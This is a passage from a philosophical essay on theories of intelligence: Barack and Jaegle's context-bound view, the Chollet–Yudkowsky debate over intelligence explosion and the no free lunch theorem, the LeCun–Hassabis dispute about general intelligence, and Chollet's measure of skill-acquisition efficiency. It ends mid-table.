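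The best-known objection is that being connected to a thinker doesn't make something part of the thinking. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, joke that if asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, Clark would have to answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle, for example, are coupled to it but are not part of it. An earlier paper of theirs, which Aizawa (2010) quotes in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2*, gives the example of a thermostat with a metal strip that controls a heater by expanding. The expansion doesn't spread to the heater.

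Adams and Aizawa want a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and they admit that psychology has no settled one. They propose that cognition involves representations whose meaning does not come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook would not qualify, because their meaning comes only from convention. Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains and tools process information differently. As evidence, they cite the brain's ability to handle language and recognize faces, which they say personal computers and phones lack. Computers now do both, so this evidence is much weaker, though the processing may still differ.

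Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the two sides are largely talking past each other. He finds it almost unintelligible to ask whether a pencil is "cognitive" by itself, and he says the same of a single neuron. Aizawa answers that it makes sense to call the left half of the brain cognitive, and that he and Fred Adams can state their objection in terms of processes anyway. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. They seem to be right about Otto and Inga. Clark and Chalmers include the notebook because it does the job of a memory, which a rock would not do even if Otto always carried it.

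Barack and Jaegle can't simply use this defence, because they don't argue that Manhattan's streets do the job of any part of a brain. They start from the premise that performance changes with context, and Adams and Aizawa argue that such dependence is not enough. The philosopher Wheeler contrasts two views of someone who solves a jigsaw by moving the pieces around. On the embedded view, the pieces help the thinking but stay outside it. On the extended view, they are part of the thinking in the same sense as the neurons. The person would do worse without the pieces on either view, so we can't use a drop in performance to decide which is correct.

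Barack and Jaegle can more easily answer the demand for a theory of what counts as cognitive, because they define intelligence by success at tasks, and a system can succeed at a task even if some of its parts do no thinking. They still have to say which parts belong to the system.

### The blow and the glass

Repeated use of the autofink test picks out everything a disposition needs in order to manifest, including things plainly outside whatever has the disposition. A glass breaks only if something strikes it, for example, but the blow is not part of the glass. Barack and Jaegle raise the same difficulty with a plant, which can produce oxygen only if it has carbon dioxide, though nobody thinks the carbon dioxide in the air is part of the plant. They call the problem "profound" and concede that the test can't solve it.

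The difficulty is more serious than they allow, because it affects the claim that agents fail the test in the first place. A sugar lump in a dry cup won't dissolve when stirred, but it is still soluble, because being soluble means that it would dissolve in water. The water belongs in the "if" part of the conditional. Barack and Jaegle treat the light bulb in this way. The circuit needs a bulb as much as a battery to give light, but they leave the bulb out of the system because the disposition is to light a bulb if someone screws one in. One could likewise say that Otto is disposed to reach a museum if he is in a city with a street grid. Wotto would then have that disposition too, even while lost in the woods, so there would be no autofink to explain.

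There are precedents for including conditions in a disposition like this. A fragile glass in protective packing would survive a blow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis preferred to say that such a glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing. Barack and Jaegle's rule for judging conditionals also counts against their view here. If we should judge a glass under the conditions that actually hold in kitchens, we can presumably judge Otto under those that actually hold in Manhattan, where he would reach the museum if he tried.

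It may not matter much whether we ascribe an ability to the agent or to the agent together with its context. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis imagines a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he and the disc came together. We could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to the disc, or that the pair is disposed to respond to the meeting of its parts. In cases without finks, he writes, "it does not matter which we say". If that is right, "Otto can navigate in Manhattan" and "Otto-in-Manhattan can navigate" may be two descriptions of one fact. Barack and Jaegle need a stronger claim, since they think only the second description names the right thing.

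The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that they depend partly on things outside their bearer. A key has the power to open a certain door. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses that power, although the key itself hasn't changed. The power belonged to the key even though it depended on the lock. By the same reasoning, Otto's ability to find the museum can depend on Manhattan and still be Otto's. So even if Barack and Jaegle have shown that the disposition depends on something outside the agent, it doesn't follow that it belongs to a system larger than the agent.

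In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) rejects McKitrick's view. He considers his own definition simpler and more consistent with the usual definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic properties. It also respects the intuition that an object would have its dispositions even if nothing else existed. On this view, the key keeps its power to open locks of a certain shape whatever happens to the door. McKitrick and Park would disagree about whether Otto loses a disposition when he leaves Manhattan or just has no chance to show it, but either could hold that the disposition belongs to Otto. Barack and Jaegle's conclusion would follow only if there were a reason to reject both views.

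### Oxygen, notebooks and language

What Barack and Jaegle offer is a rule for sorting a disposition's requirements into parts of the system and mere outside conditions. For a given agent and type of task, something in the context is part of the system if it meets two conditions:

1. It belongs to the minimal system that passes the autofink test, meaning the one with the fewest parts.
2. It is not present across types of task.

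The second condition is specificity. Otto can't find his way without oxygen, but he can't play tennis or do mathematics without it either, so oxygen isn't added to the agent. Otto himself is also present in everything he does, but Barack and Jaegle exempt him because asking what to add to an agent already assumes an agent. They claim only that the two conditions work for a range of central cases, not that they are necessary or sufficient.

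This criterion gives the right result for oxygen but not for carbon dioxide. A plant needs carbon dioxide for photosynthesis, but it could draw up water or bend towards the light for an hour or two without any. Carbon dioxide is therefore specific to one of the things a plant does and would count as part of the system, although Barack and Jaegle introduced it as an obvious example of something outside. The blow that breaks a glass would also be wrongly included, since a glass needs a blow to break but not to hold water. Barack and Jaegle could exclude the blow as a stimulus, but the street grid could then be excluded as part of the stimulus too.

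Language poses the opposite problem. Barack and Jaegle list it among the parts of context that typically make humans intelligent, but people use it in almost everything they do. If oxygen is excluded because it is needed everywhere, then language should be excluded too, along with writing, number systems and a phone that someone uses all day.

Whether a notebook qualifies depends on how its owner uses it. Notto's contains directions for Manhattan, so it is specific to navigation. The original Otto consults his notebook about everything, can easily get at the information in it and trusts it automatically. Clark and Chalmers count all three in the notebook's favour. Their case for including it grows stronger as it becomes more like a memory, but a notebook consulted about everything fails the specificity condition.

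Barack and Jaegle could reply that the relevant part is the page with directions to the museum, which is useful for nothing else. But the same could be said of the oxygen that Otto breathes on the way there. Their reply would need a rule for how finely to divide things into parts, and another for when two tasks are of the same type. Barack and Jaegle themselves say that how to tell tasks apart is unresolved.

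Even Notto's notebook does not clearly meet the requirement of a minimal system. Otto reaches the museum without a notebook, so the smallest system that gets there consists of Otto and the streets. The notebook becomes necessary only if the task is to arrive within, say, an hour. Changing the standard of success can therefore move a tool into or out of the intelligent system.

### AlphaGo part by part

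Barack and Jaegle don't discuss AlphaGo, but their conditions should apply to it. Applying them requires first deciding what counts as the agent. Suppose the agent consists only of the trained policy and value networks, and everything else is context. The table applies the conditions to five things involved in the Seoul match.

| Part | Does playing Go require it? | Do other types of task use it? | Result |
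|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Outside the system |
| Processors | Yes | Yes | Outside the system |
| Tree search | No, but AlphaGo plays better with it | Yes, similar methods work in other games | Outside the system |
| Rules of Go | Yes | No | Part of the system |
| Opponent at Go | Yes | No | Part of the system |

This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect. The system includes the rules, which define the task, and the opponent, who is trying to stop AlphaGo from succeeding, but not the processors and the search, which help choose the moves.

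Barack and Jaegle do have a broader definition of an agent, as a policy that turns states and rewards into actions together with the apparatus that carries it out. AlphaGo's policy in this sense is its whole way of getting from a position to a move, so the search and the processors belong to the agent without having to pass the test. That is more sensible, but it means that the definition of the agent largely decides what counts as agent and what counts as context. The processors do the same work whether we count them as apparatus, and so as part of the agent, or as context. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, criticize Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence for assuming a clear boundary between agent and environment before any theory has explained how the boundary forms. Barack and Jaegle openly make a similar assumption.

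Whether the search belongs to the minimal system again depends on the standard of success. AlphaGo's policy network could play Go, and beat Pachi, without looking ahead, so the search isn't needed to play a decent game. It may well be needed to beat Lee Sedol, depending on how much strength it adds.

The opponent is a more serious problem. AlphaGo can't win a game of Go without someone to play against, and a Go opponent is no use for doing sums or finding a museum. Lee is therefore part of AlphaGo-in-context, the system that beat him, and by the same reasoning AlphaGo is part of Lee-in-context. The two systems then contain the same person, the same program and the same rules, but one won the match and the other lost it. They differ only in which member we call the agent, and it is hard to see how that could explain the result unless the strength belongs to the agents after all.

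Barack and Jaegle draw a distinction, for another purpose, that offers a solution. Some features of a context are like the parameters m and b in the equation for a straight line, y = mx + b, which determine which line it is. Changing these features gives a different agent-in-context. Other features can change freely, like the variables x and y, which take different values along the same line. Barack and Jaegle use this distinction to answer the possible objection that every small change of context creates a new system, so that Otto in the morning is not comparable with Otto in the evening.

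If opponents are variables, AlphaGo-in-context remains the same system whoever it plays, and we can ask how it does against each opponent. This also naturally describes Wakeling and Bak's network, which did brilliantly against one population and might do badly against another. But Barack and Jaegle decline to say which features are parameters and which are variables. If the opponent can be a variable, so can the street grid, the time limit and the size of the board. Once the whole context is variable, we are left with an agent that does well in some conditions and badly in others, and defenders of the capacity view could easily accept that.

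AlphaGo learned from games between people on the KGS server, but nobody on KGS helped it during the match. Clark and Chalmers count something external as part of a thought process only if it plays an active role at the time, so they would have no reason to include those games. Barack and Jaegle, by contrast, mention training data as part of the context of an experiment. If past games count as part of AlphaGo's context, Lee's teachers and the games he studied should count as part of his.

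### What would follow from the view

Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is context-bound. They point out that researchers used to underrate animals because they tested them in settings very unlike the ones the animals were adapted to. They illustrate the point with Fred, a prehistoric master maker of stone axes, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George produces far better tools with far less effort and would do better on a modern aptitude test. But Fred outperformed his rivals in a difficult craft and would do much better than George on a test of the skills that mattered in his own world. We can't settle which of them is more intelligent by imagining that Fred had grown up in George's time, because Fred succeeded partly through his ability to submit to years of strict apprenticeship, which might not help him there.

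They also hold that intelligence is specific to particular tasks. Doing a mathematics exam with a calculator requires different skills from doing it without one, so changing the context can change the task. In their view, the g factor measures a disposition to do well on intelligence tests in settings like classrooms, and experiments must establish any link with performance elsewhere. They treat Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as the ability to do one more particular task, earning as much reward as possible under a given set of weights.

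Finally, they call intelligence incommensurable, meaning that no single scale can compare different agents in different contexts. They still allow comparisons on a stated measure. Otto navigates better with a notebook than without one, and on their account we can say that AlphaGo did better than Lee at winning games of Go under the conditions of the Seoul match. But they reject using such comparisons to rank intelligence as such.

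Most of this could be true even if the disposition belongs to the agent alone. Fred and George could each have dispositions that suit one period better than the other, just as two cars can suit different surfaces.

Barack and Jaegle claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the strict sense is impossible, because there is no such thing as a disposition to perform tasks in general. They consider the objection that someone might build a system better than the smartest human at every task people now do. They reply that its arrival would change the context for people too. Humans would then live with new technology, including the system itself, and it would be unfair to compare the machine with humans who had been cut off from it.

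That may be a good reason to expect that people equipped with such a system would achieve more than people do today, but it's no reason to think that nobody could build one. Many people who talk about AGI mean a system that could do the full range of human work, given electricity, suitable hardware and access to the necessary information, and the argument doesn't rule that out. Barack and Jaegle are more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they call a truly general AI incoherent "unless the operative notion of generality is somehow qualified". They apply the same standard to people, who in their view don't have general intelligence to any degree.

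## The view that no intelligence is general, and the replies to it

Five years before Barack and Jaegle denied that people have general intelligence, François Chollet did the same in an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet was then an engineer at Google and had created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. He argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would build a better one, and so on, until machines were far more intelligent than people. He thought this idea rested on a mistake about intelligence, which he called "situational".

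Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the essay at length and answers it point by point. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In the quoted passages, Chollet argued that the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result, rules out general intelligence. He also suggested that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body might not learn to use eight arms or survive more than a few days, because it comes prepared for hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. He wrote that children who grow up without human culture never develop human intelligence, and that most of what people can do depends on books, computers and institutions outside any single brain.

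In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, François Chollet complained that people who expect an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a property of an isolated brain, like the height of a building. He thinks it emerges from a brain, a body and an environment together. Einstein might have stayed a patent clerk if he had not met the right problem at the right time, and a person without a problem has only "potential intelligence". But potential intelligence sounds much like the disposition that Legg and Hutter call intelligence, so this part of the disagreement may be about words, though the claim that no intelligence is general is more substantial.

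### The no free lunch theorem

David Wolpert and others proved the first no free lunch theorems in the 1990s. The simplest version for learning concerns a learner that sees the correct labels of some inputs and has to predict the rest. Suppose that there are finitely many inputs, and that an unknown function gives each of them the label 0 or 1. The theorem, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, present it, then comes to this:

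Any learner's accuracy on the inputs left out of its training, averaged over all possible functions with equal weight, is exactly 50%, no matter which inputs are left out.

With three inputs, A, B and C, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions. The learner sees the labels of A and B and predicts the label of C. The table compares two learners. The copier repeats the label of A and B if they match, and predicts 0 if they differ. The contrarian always predicts the opposite.

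| Labels of A and B | Label of C | Copier predicts | Contrarian predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 (right) |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) |

Each of the 16 possible learners is right for four of the eight functions, a score of 50%. Any pair of labels for A and B fits exactly two functions, and those two disagree about C. The learner can't tell them apart, so it makes the same prediction for both and is right for one of them. There are 16 possible learners because a learner makes one of two predictions for each of the four pairs of labels.

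A companion theorem covers search, such as finding the lowest point of an unknown landscape. Over all possible landscapes, a method that walks uphill does as well as one that walks downhill. This theorem is closer to Chollet's wording that no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems.

These results depend on the equal weights. If the two functions with three identical labels each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six have 1/12 each, the copier is right two times in three and the contrarian one time in three. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse an old criticism of the theorem, that equal weights amount to assuming a world in which nobody can learn anything. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of someone who thinks all sequences of coin flips are equally likely. After seeing a thousand heads in a row, that person must still give tails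 a 50% chance on the next flip.

Wolpert doesn't think the world is like this. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he describes the equal weights as a tool for proving things about other distributions. He also warns that unequal weights do not by themselves show which method to use. In the three-input example, for instance, the contrarian is right two times in three if the two functions with a probability of 1/4 are those in which A and B agree and C differs.

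Wolpert's main illustration compares cross-validation, in which researchers hold back part of their data and choose the method that predicts it best, with anti-cross-validation, in which they choose the method that predicts it worst. The two do equally well on new inputs when averaged over all functions with equal weight. Wolpert doesn't expect any scientist to switch, but he says that nobody has managed to formalize the assumption that would justify preferring cross-validation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because equal weighting is also an assumption and he has given no good reason to start from it.

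*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) also offers evidence about what real problems are like. The chance that a random string of bits has a description at least 100 bits shorter than itself is less than 1 in 10²⁹. Yet when the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, they could greatly shorten the labels of most of them. They also trained networks designed for images to predict clicks on advertisements and airline delays, with the columns of each table laid out as if they were pixels. The networks learned these tasks too, although such data have no spatial structure. This suggests that quite different problems share some structure, and that one learner can exploit it in many of them.

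The evidence is biased because people tend to collect datasets in which they expect to find something. But the same bias affects any list of tasks that people care about, and those are the tasks on which anyone would want to compare a person with a machine. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) go further in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, arguing that a single bias towards simplicity is enough for success on all interesting problems.

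The theorem shows that a learner can do better than chance only by favouring some possibilities over others, and that it will do worse wherever the favoured possibilities don't hold. This doesn't rule out general intelligence in this world, but a claim that someone is generally intelligent must specify a range of problems, even if the range is as wide as "the problems that this universe tends to produce".

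### Ordering predictors by breadth

Yudkowsky argues that learners can still be more or less general over such a range. He compares four ways of predicting the next item in a sequence of heads (H) and tails (T), such as a series of coin flips.

The narrowest always gives heads a probability of 73%. Laplace's rule of succession, the next, starts from ignorance of how the coin is biased. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of

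(h + 1) / (n + 2)

so the first prediction is 1/2, and after four heads in a row tails still has a chance of 1/6. The third predictor is a person. The broadest is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every program that could produce the sequence, gives shorter programs exponentially more weight, and keeps those that fit the data so far. No computer can actually carry it out.

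| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | HTTHTTHTT… | Any sequence from a short program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73% | Ideal from the start | Never learns | Never learns | Rarely |
| Laplace's rule | Learns | Learns | Settles on 1/3 heads | Rarely |
| Person | Learns roughly | Learns roughly | Learns | Sometimes |
| Solomonoff induction | Learns | Learns | Learns | Learns |

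In this example, greater breadth reduces accuracy surprisingly little. One way to score a predictor is to multiply the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes. If the 73% coin lands heads 146 times in 200 flips, the fixed rule scores about 13 times as high as Laplace's rule. If the 7% coin lands heads 14 times in 200, Laplace's rule scores about 10⁸⁴ times as high as the fixed rule. If a fair coin lands heads 100 times in 200, the best policy is a constant 50%, and it scores only about 11 times as high as Laplace's rule.

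The person's place in the order is less secure, because many people expect tails after a run of heads, and Laplace's rule would predict many ordinary coins better than they would. Yudkowsky calls the ordering informal and means it to hold only for large enough steps. It seems right in that sense, because a person can recognize far more kinds of pattern than Laplace's rule can, even if the rule is better at estimating a simple frequency.

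Some pairs of learners have no such order. A rule that always says 73% and one that always says 7% suit different coins, and neither is broader. There is also no top to the order among methods that a computer can run. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, discusses an argument of the philosopher Hilary Putnam about learners that see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and succeed if all their predictions are right from some point on. The argument has two steps:

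1. Take any learning machine T and build a sequence against it. At each step, work out what T would predict next and make the next item the opposite. T is wrong about every item of this sequence.
2. Build a second machine that predicts this sequence for as long as the data match it, and after the first mismatch does whatever T would do.

The second machine eventually gets right every sequence that T does, plus one more. The construction works for any T, so for every learning machine there is a better one. Chollet's claim that there is no general intelligence is therefore true if "general" means that nothing could be broader, at least for anything that a computer could run. It is false if "general" is a matter of degree, because the second machine is more general than the first. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that generality come in degrees. Solomonoff induction can rank above all the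 machines in his list because it is not a machine that anyone could build.

### The octopus, the child and civilisation

How a human brain would fare in an octopus body depends on whether the part that controls movement is more like the 73% rule or Laplace's rule. Yudkowsky says it could be either. More hopefully, he suggests it may be like a Laplace rule that starts with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. Its first prediction would be exactly 73%, but after a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its prediction would fall to about 13%. A brain like this would control its new body very badly at first and then improve. Yudkowsky adds that people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

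Nobody has tried the octopus experiment, so both sides are guessing. A commenter in a LessWrong forum thread, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions a loosely related experiment in which researchers used gene therapy to add a colour to the vision of monkeys whose brains had already developed, and the monkeys' brains adapted to it. Even if a human brain did fail in an octopus's body, an octopus's brain would presumably fail in a human body too. The example can show that both animals are specialized, but not that they are equally specialized, which Chollet would need to show to treat human intelligence as just another local adaptation.

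Yudkowsky argues that human intelligence is more general than an octopus's because people have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not, though evolution prepared neither for a vacuum. This is a fair point about the species, but the astronauts relied on rockets and spacesuits that hundreds of thousands of people had helped to make. A person alone could not have reached the Moon either. So the Moon landings are better evidence for the breadth of human society than for the breadth of one human brain.

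Chollet admits that evidence about children raised without human culture is scarce. Such children have usually suffered severe neglect too, so it is hard to say how much of the damage comes from the lack of culture. If he is right about them, human intelligence needs culture to develop, but it doesn't follow that the intelligence is stored in the culture. Yudkowsky points out that the visual cortex also fails to develop properly without light, yet nobody concludes that the light contains the ability to see. Brains can evolve to depend on anything that has always been present during development, as other humans have been for human children.

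A better test of what the brain contributes would keep the culture the same and change the brain. Psychologists have done something like this by raising chimpanzees in human homes, and the chimpanzees did not learn to talk. Culture and brain both seem to be necessary, so neither the case of the neglected child nor that of the chimpanzees can show that one of them explains the whole difference.

Chollet's argument from civilisation is stronger. A clever person born 10,000 years ago might have known one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. The same person born today could become an engineer. In the Lex Fridman interview, Chollet describes science as a problem-solving system that already exceeds any individual and relies on books, computers and institutions as well as brains. The unaided brain clearly does not account for all of this.

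Yudkowsky mostly accepts Chollet's description but rejects what Chollet infers from it. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and this didn't stop humans from becoming much more capable than chimpanzees. He proposes that any argument that context limits intelligence is flawed if it would also have ruled out this gap. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that high intelligence alone rarely explains why some people change history. But he thinks that anyone who could simulate a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate science. Even if civilisation is a system of many brains and tools, faster brains would still improve one part of it. How much the whole system gained would depend on how soon another part, such as the speed of experiments, became the bottleneck.

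Chollet later took a more moderate view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which also proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently an agent learns. He concedes that the problems people meet in this universe are nothing like a uniform random sample of all possible problems. He now treats generality as a spectrum and compares it to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved on the African savannah and can also swim the Channel and climb Everest, but they would be useless on the surface of Venus.

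Chollet supports the comparison with a puzzle that involves linking a set of points by the shortest route. People are almost perfect at it when there are few points, perhaps because it resembles finding one's way around. When psychologists ask for the longest route instead, people do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. People also solve shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. These results show some limits of human ability, but it could still be much broader than an octopus's, and Chollet no longer seems to deny that.

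### How far AlphaGo Zero's success carries

Yudkowsky uses Go as an example of a machine succeeding without a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. People have built up their knowledge of how to play over many centuries, and professionals learn it as children from stronger players and old games. He doubts that even the most talented person could reinvent it alone and then beat a professional of the lowest rank. AlphaGo Zero overtook all this knowledge in days without inheriting any of it, and he asks why another program should not overtake the human understanding of how to reason or do science.

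The example refutes the general claim that no single system can get much further than human civilisation has through long collective effort. It also weakens any argument that a machine would need culture to learn something just because people did. Yudkowsky adds that Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, guided by four strong players, so adding more people does not reliably add much strength.

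Although AlphaGo Zero did without human knowledge of Go, it still depended on civilisation for its designers, their mathematics and its processors. Go also has several features that make learning alone unusually easy. The program had the exact rules, so it could simulate games perfectly. Each game used very few resources and ended with a clear winner, and the program always had an opponent of its own strength. At one attempt a day, the 4.9 million games of its first run would have taken more than 13,000 years. A medical trial, by contrast, takes much longer than a day, and its result may be hard to interpret.

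Chollet argues in his 2019 paper that unlimited practice can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task without making the system better at anything else. His extreme case is a program that stores an enormous number of situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With enough examples it could play any video game well, but it would have hardly any ability to generalize. He contrasts games with driving, where he cites a report that 30 million training situations were not enough for a network that learned from examples alone. AlphaGo's value network learned from the same number of Go positions. The comparison is from 2019 and doesn't establish what later methods can or can't do, but it does show that situations vary much more in driving than in Go.

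AlphaGo Zero is plainly more than a lookup table, since it plays well in positions it has never seen. But its results at Go can't show how far this ability extends beyond Go. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper on machine abilities, argues more generally that excellence at one type of task doesn't justify assuming a broad capacity, and that odd mistakes don't disprove one.

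Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between the problems that AlphaGo Zero solves and those that people solve, only a progression from narrower to more general. That is plausible, and some tasks outside games do share Go's advantages. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, and software often comes with automatic tests, so a system can practise on either without waiting for real-world results. For such tasks, AlphaGo Zero's success is fairly strong evidence of how well a machine could do. The evidence gets weaker as attempts become slower or more expensive, and as people find it harder to agree on what counts as success. For founding a company or raising a child, it is hardly evidence at all, and predicting how well a machine would do requires looking at machines that attempt something similar.

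### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave his post as Meta's leading AI researcher, revived the strong claim in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. He thinks people are terrible at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to explore large trees of moves, and he said much the same about Go. Memory for search can't be the whole explanation in Go, since AlphaGo's policy network beat a strong searching program without using any lookahead itself.

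Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026) that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Programs beat him easily, and writing such a program is no longer difficult. If the best that humans can do after a lifetime of practice is poor by any objective measure, they argue, then humans cannot adapt to just anything, and calling them general overstates their ability.

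The claim about Carlsen is true but limited, and it applies equally to Lee Sedol. Adding programs to an Elo pool moves every human down the list. But by the same reasoning, the programs would become bad at chess as soon as someone built better ones. More importantly, how well people do one thing is different from how many things they can do. Someone who speaks twenty languages with an accent has a broader command of languages than a native speaker of one, even though the native speaker speaks that language better. Carlsen's losses to computers show that human chess is far below the best possible play. To show that human ability is narrow, Goldfeder and colleagues would need many tasks that people can't learn to do even badly. They mention echolocation as something that animals do and humans can't do at a high level, and Chollet's four-dimensional puzzles would be better evidence for their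 view than chess is.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite resources favour specialists. If a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share falls to zero, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it. This assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. When tasks have a common structure, the same learning can serve many of them, as Goldblum and colleagues found with their image networks. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that training on several tasks can also hurt performance when the tasks conflict. Their practical advice, that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry, may well be sound, but it leaves open how broad a single system could be if its owner accepted less than the best performance.

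Hassabis answered LeCun publicly on X in December 2025, before the paper appeared. He wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, by the no free lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he held that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can carry out any program if it has unlimited memory, and that the brain's architecture could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. On the chess example, he replied that Carlsen may not play perfectly, but that it is remarkable that someone with a brain evolved for hunting and gathering can play so well, and that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

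Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they have not confused the two ideas, because humans have neither universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense nor what Hassabis seems to mean by general intelligence, the ability to adapt to any computable task given the resources. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines. Even if brains are, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

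A finite memory can certainly represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. Suppose a function answers yes or no for every situation that 50 binary features can describe. There are 2⁵⁰ such situations, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, so there are 2 to the power of that number of possible functions. A memory of 10¹⁵ bits, about 125 terabytes, has 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ possible states, so it can represent at most that many functions, which is practically none of the total. But this is true of every physical system, including an octopus and any future AI. If they all score practically zero, we can't use the score to judge whether one is more general than another. The count also gives every possible function the same weight, as the no free lunch theorem does, although nearly all of them are patternless and nobody would want to learn them.

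Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault of being too easy to meet. With unlimited memory, a cheap laptop is a Turing machine too. It can run any program someone gives it, but this doesn't make it intelligent, since somebody still has to find the program. The standard should be how much an agent can learn with realistic amounts of time and data, and Hassabis does not think machines have matched people there. He said at Davos in January 2026 that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", as Fortune (2026) reported, and listed gaps in how today's systems learn. His remark about inventing chess is a better argument because it concerns things people have done, though they did most of them over generations and with a great deal of help. Part of the generality that Hassabis sees in the human brain also depends on pencil and paper. A brain comes close to a Turing machine only if it has somewhere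 to write, because nobody can hold the steps of a long calculation in their head.

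## The view that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills

Roughly speaking, Chollet set out in 2019 to measure how much an agent can learn from a realistic amount of time and data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks within a stated range. He treats skill as only the product of this process.

In Chollet's view, developers can give a program skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

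Nobody is born knowing chess or Go, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and Chollet thinks the same ability would have let them learn many other things. If he is right, Lee Sedol's strength at Go is evidence that he could learn many other skills, while AlphaGo's strength alone is not evidence that it could. The evidence about Lee is only moderate, because he had spent most of his life on one game.

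Chollet also distinguishes between a learning system and the program it produces. With AlphaGo Zero, the training method does the learning, and the finished player is what he calls a skill program, which has no intelligence of its own. By this standard, the version of AlphaGo that faced Lee in Seoul was not intelligent during the match, however well it played, because it had stopped learning, while Lee could still learn from each game.

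### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, the definition is:

intelligence = average over the scope of [value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The full version also weights each possible course of training by its probability and leaves out those that don't reach the required skill, so a learner that succeeds only half the time gets about half the credit. In the definitions below, K is the length of the shortest program, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, and S is the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

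- **Scope** is the set of tasks on which the comparison rests. Each task has a value, and Chollet accepts that the values are subjective. He recommends tasks that people can learn and care about.
- **Skill** is a fixed level of performance that counts as solving the task.
- **Priors** are the share of S that the learner already contains before training, or [K(S) − K(S given the learner)] / K(S).
- **Experience** is the relevant information in each step of training that is still new to the learner, added up over all the steps and divided by K(S). A slow learner that needs to see the same thing twice pays for it twice.
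- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of S that is still missing when one has both the untrained learner and T, the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. It equals K(S given the learner and T) / K(S).

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with labelled points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Storing more isn't always better, since the short rule would have been right if −0.1 had been false. The example shows that a test can require something that the simplest solution to the practice problems lacks. If that solution is good enough for the test, the generalization difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

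Suppose three learners reach the same skill at a task, and S is 1,000 bits long:

| Invented shares of S | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Difficulty / (priors + experience) |
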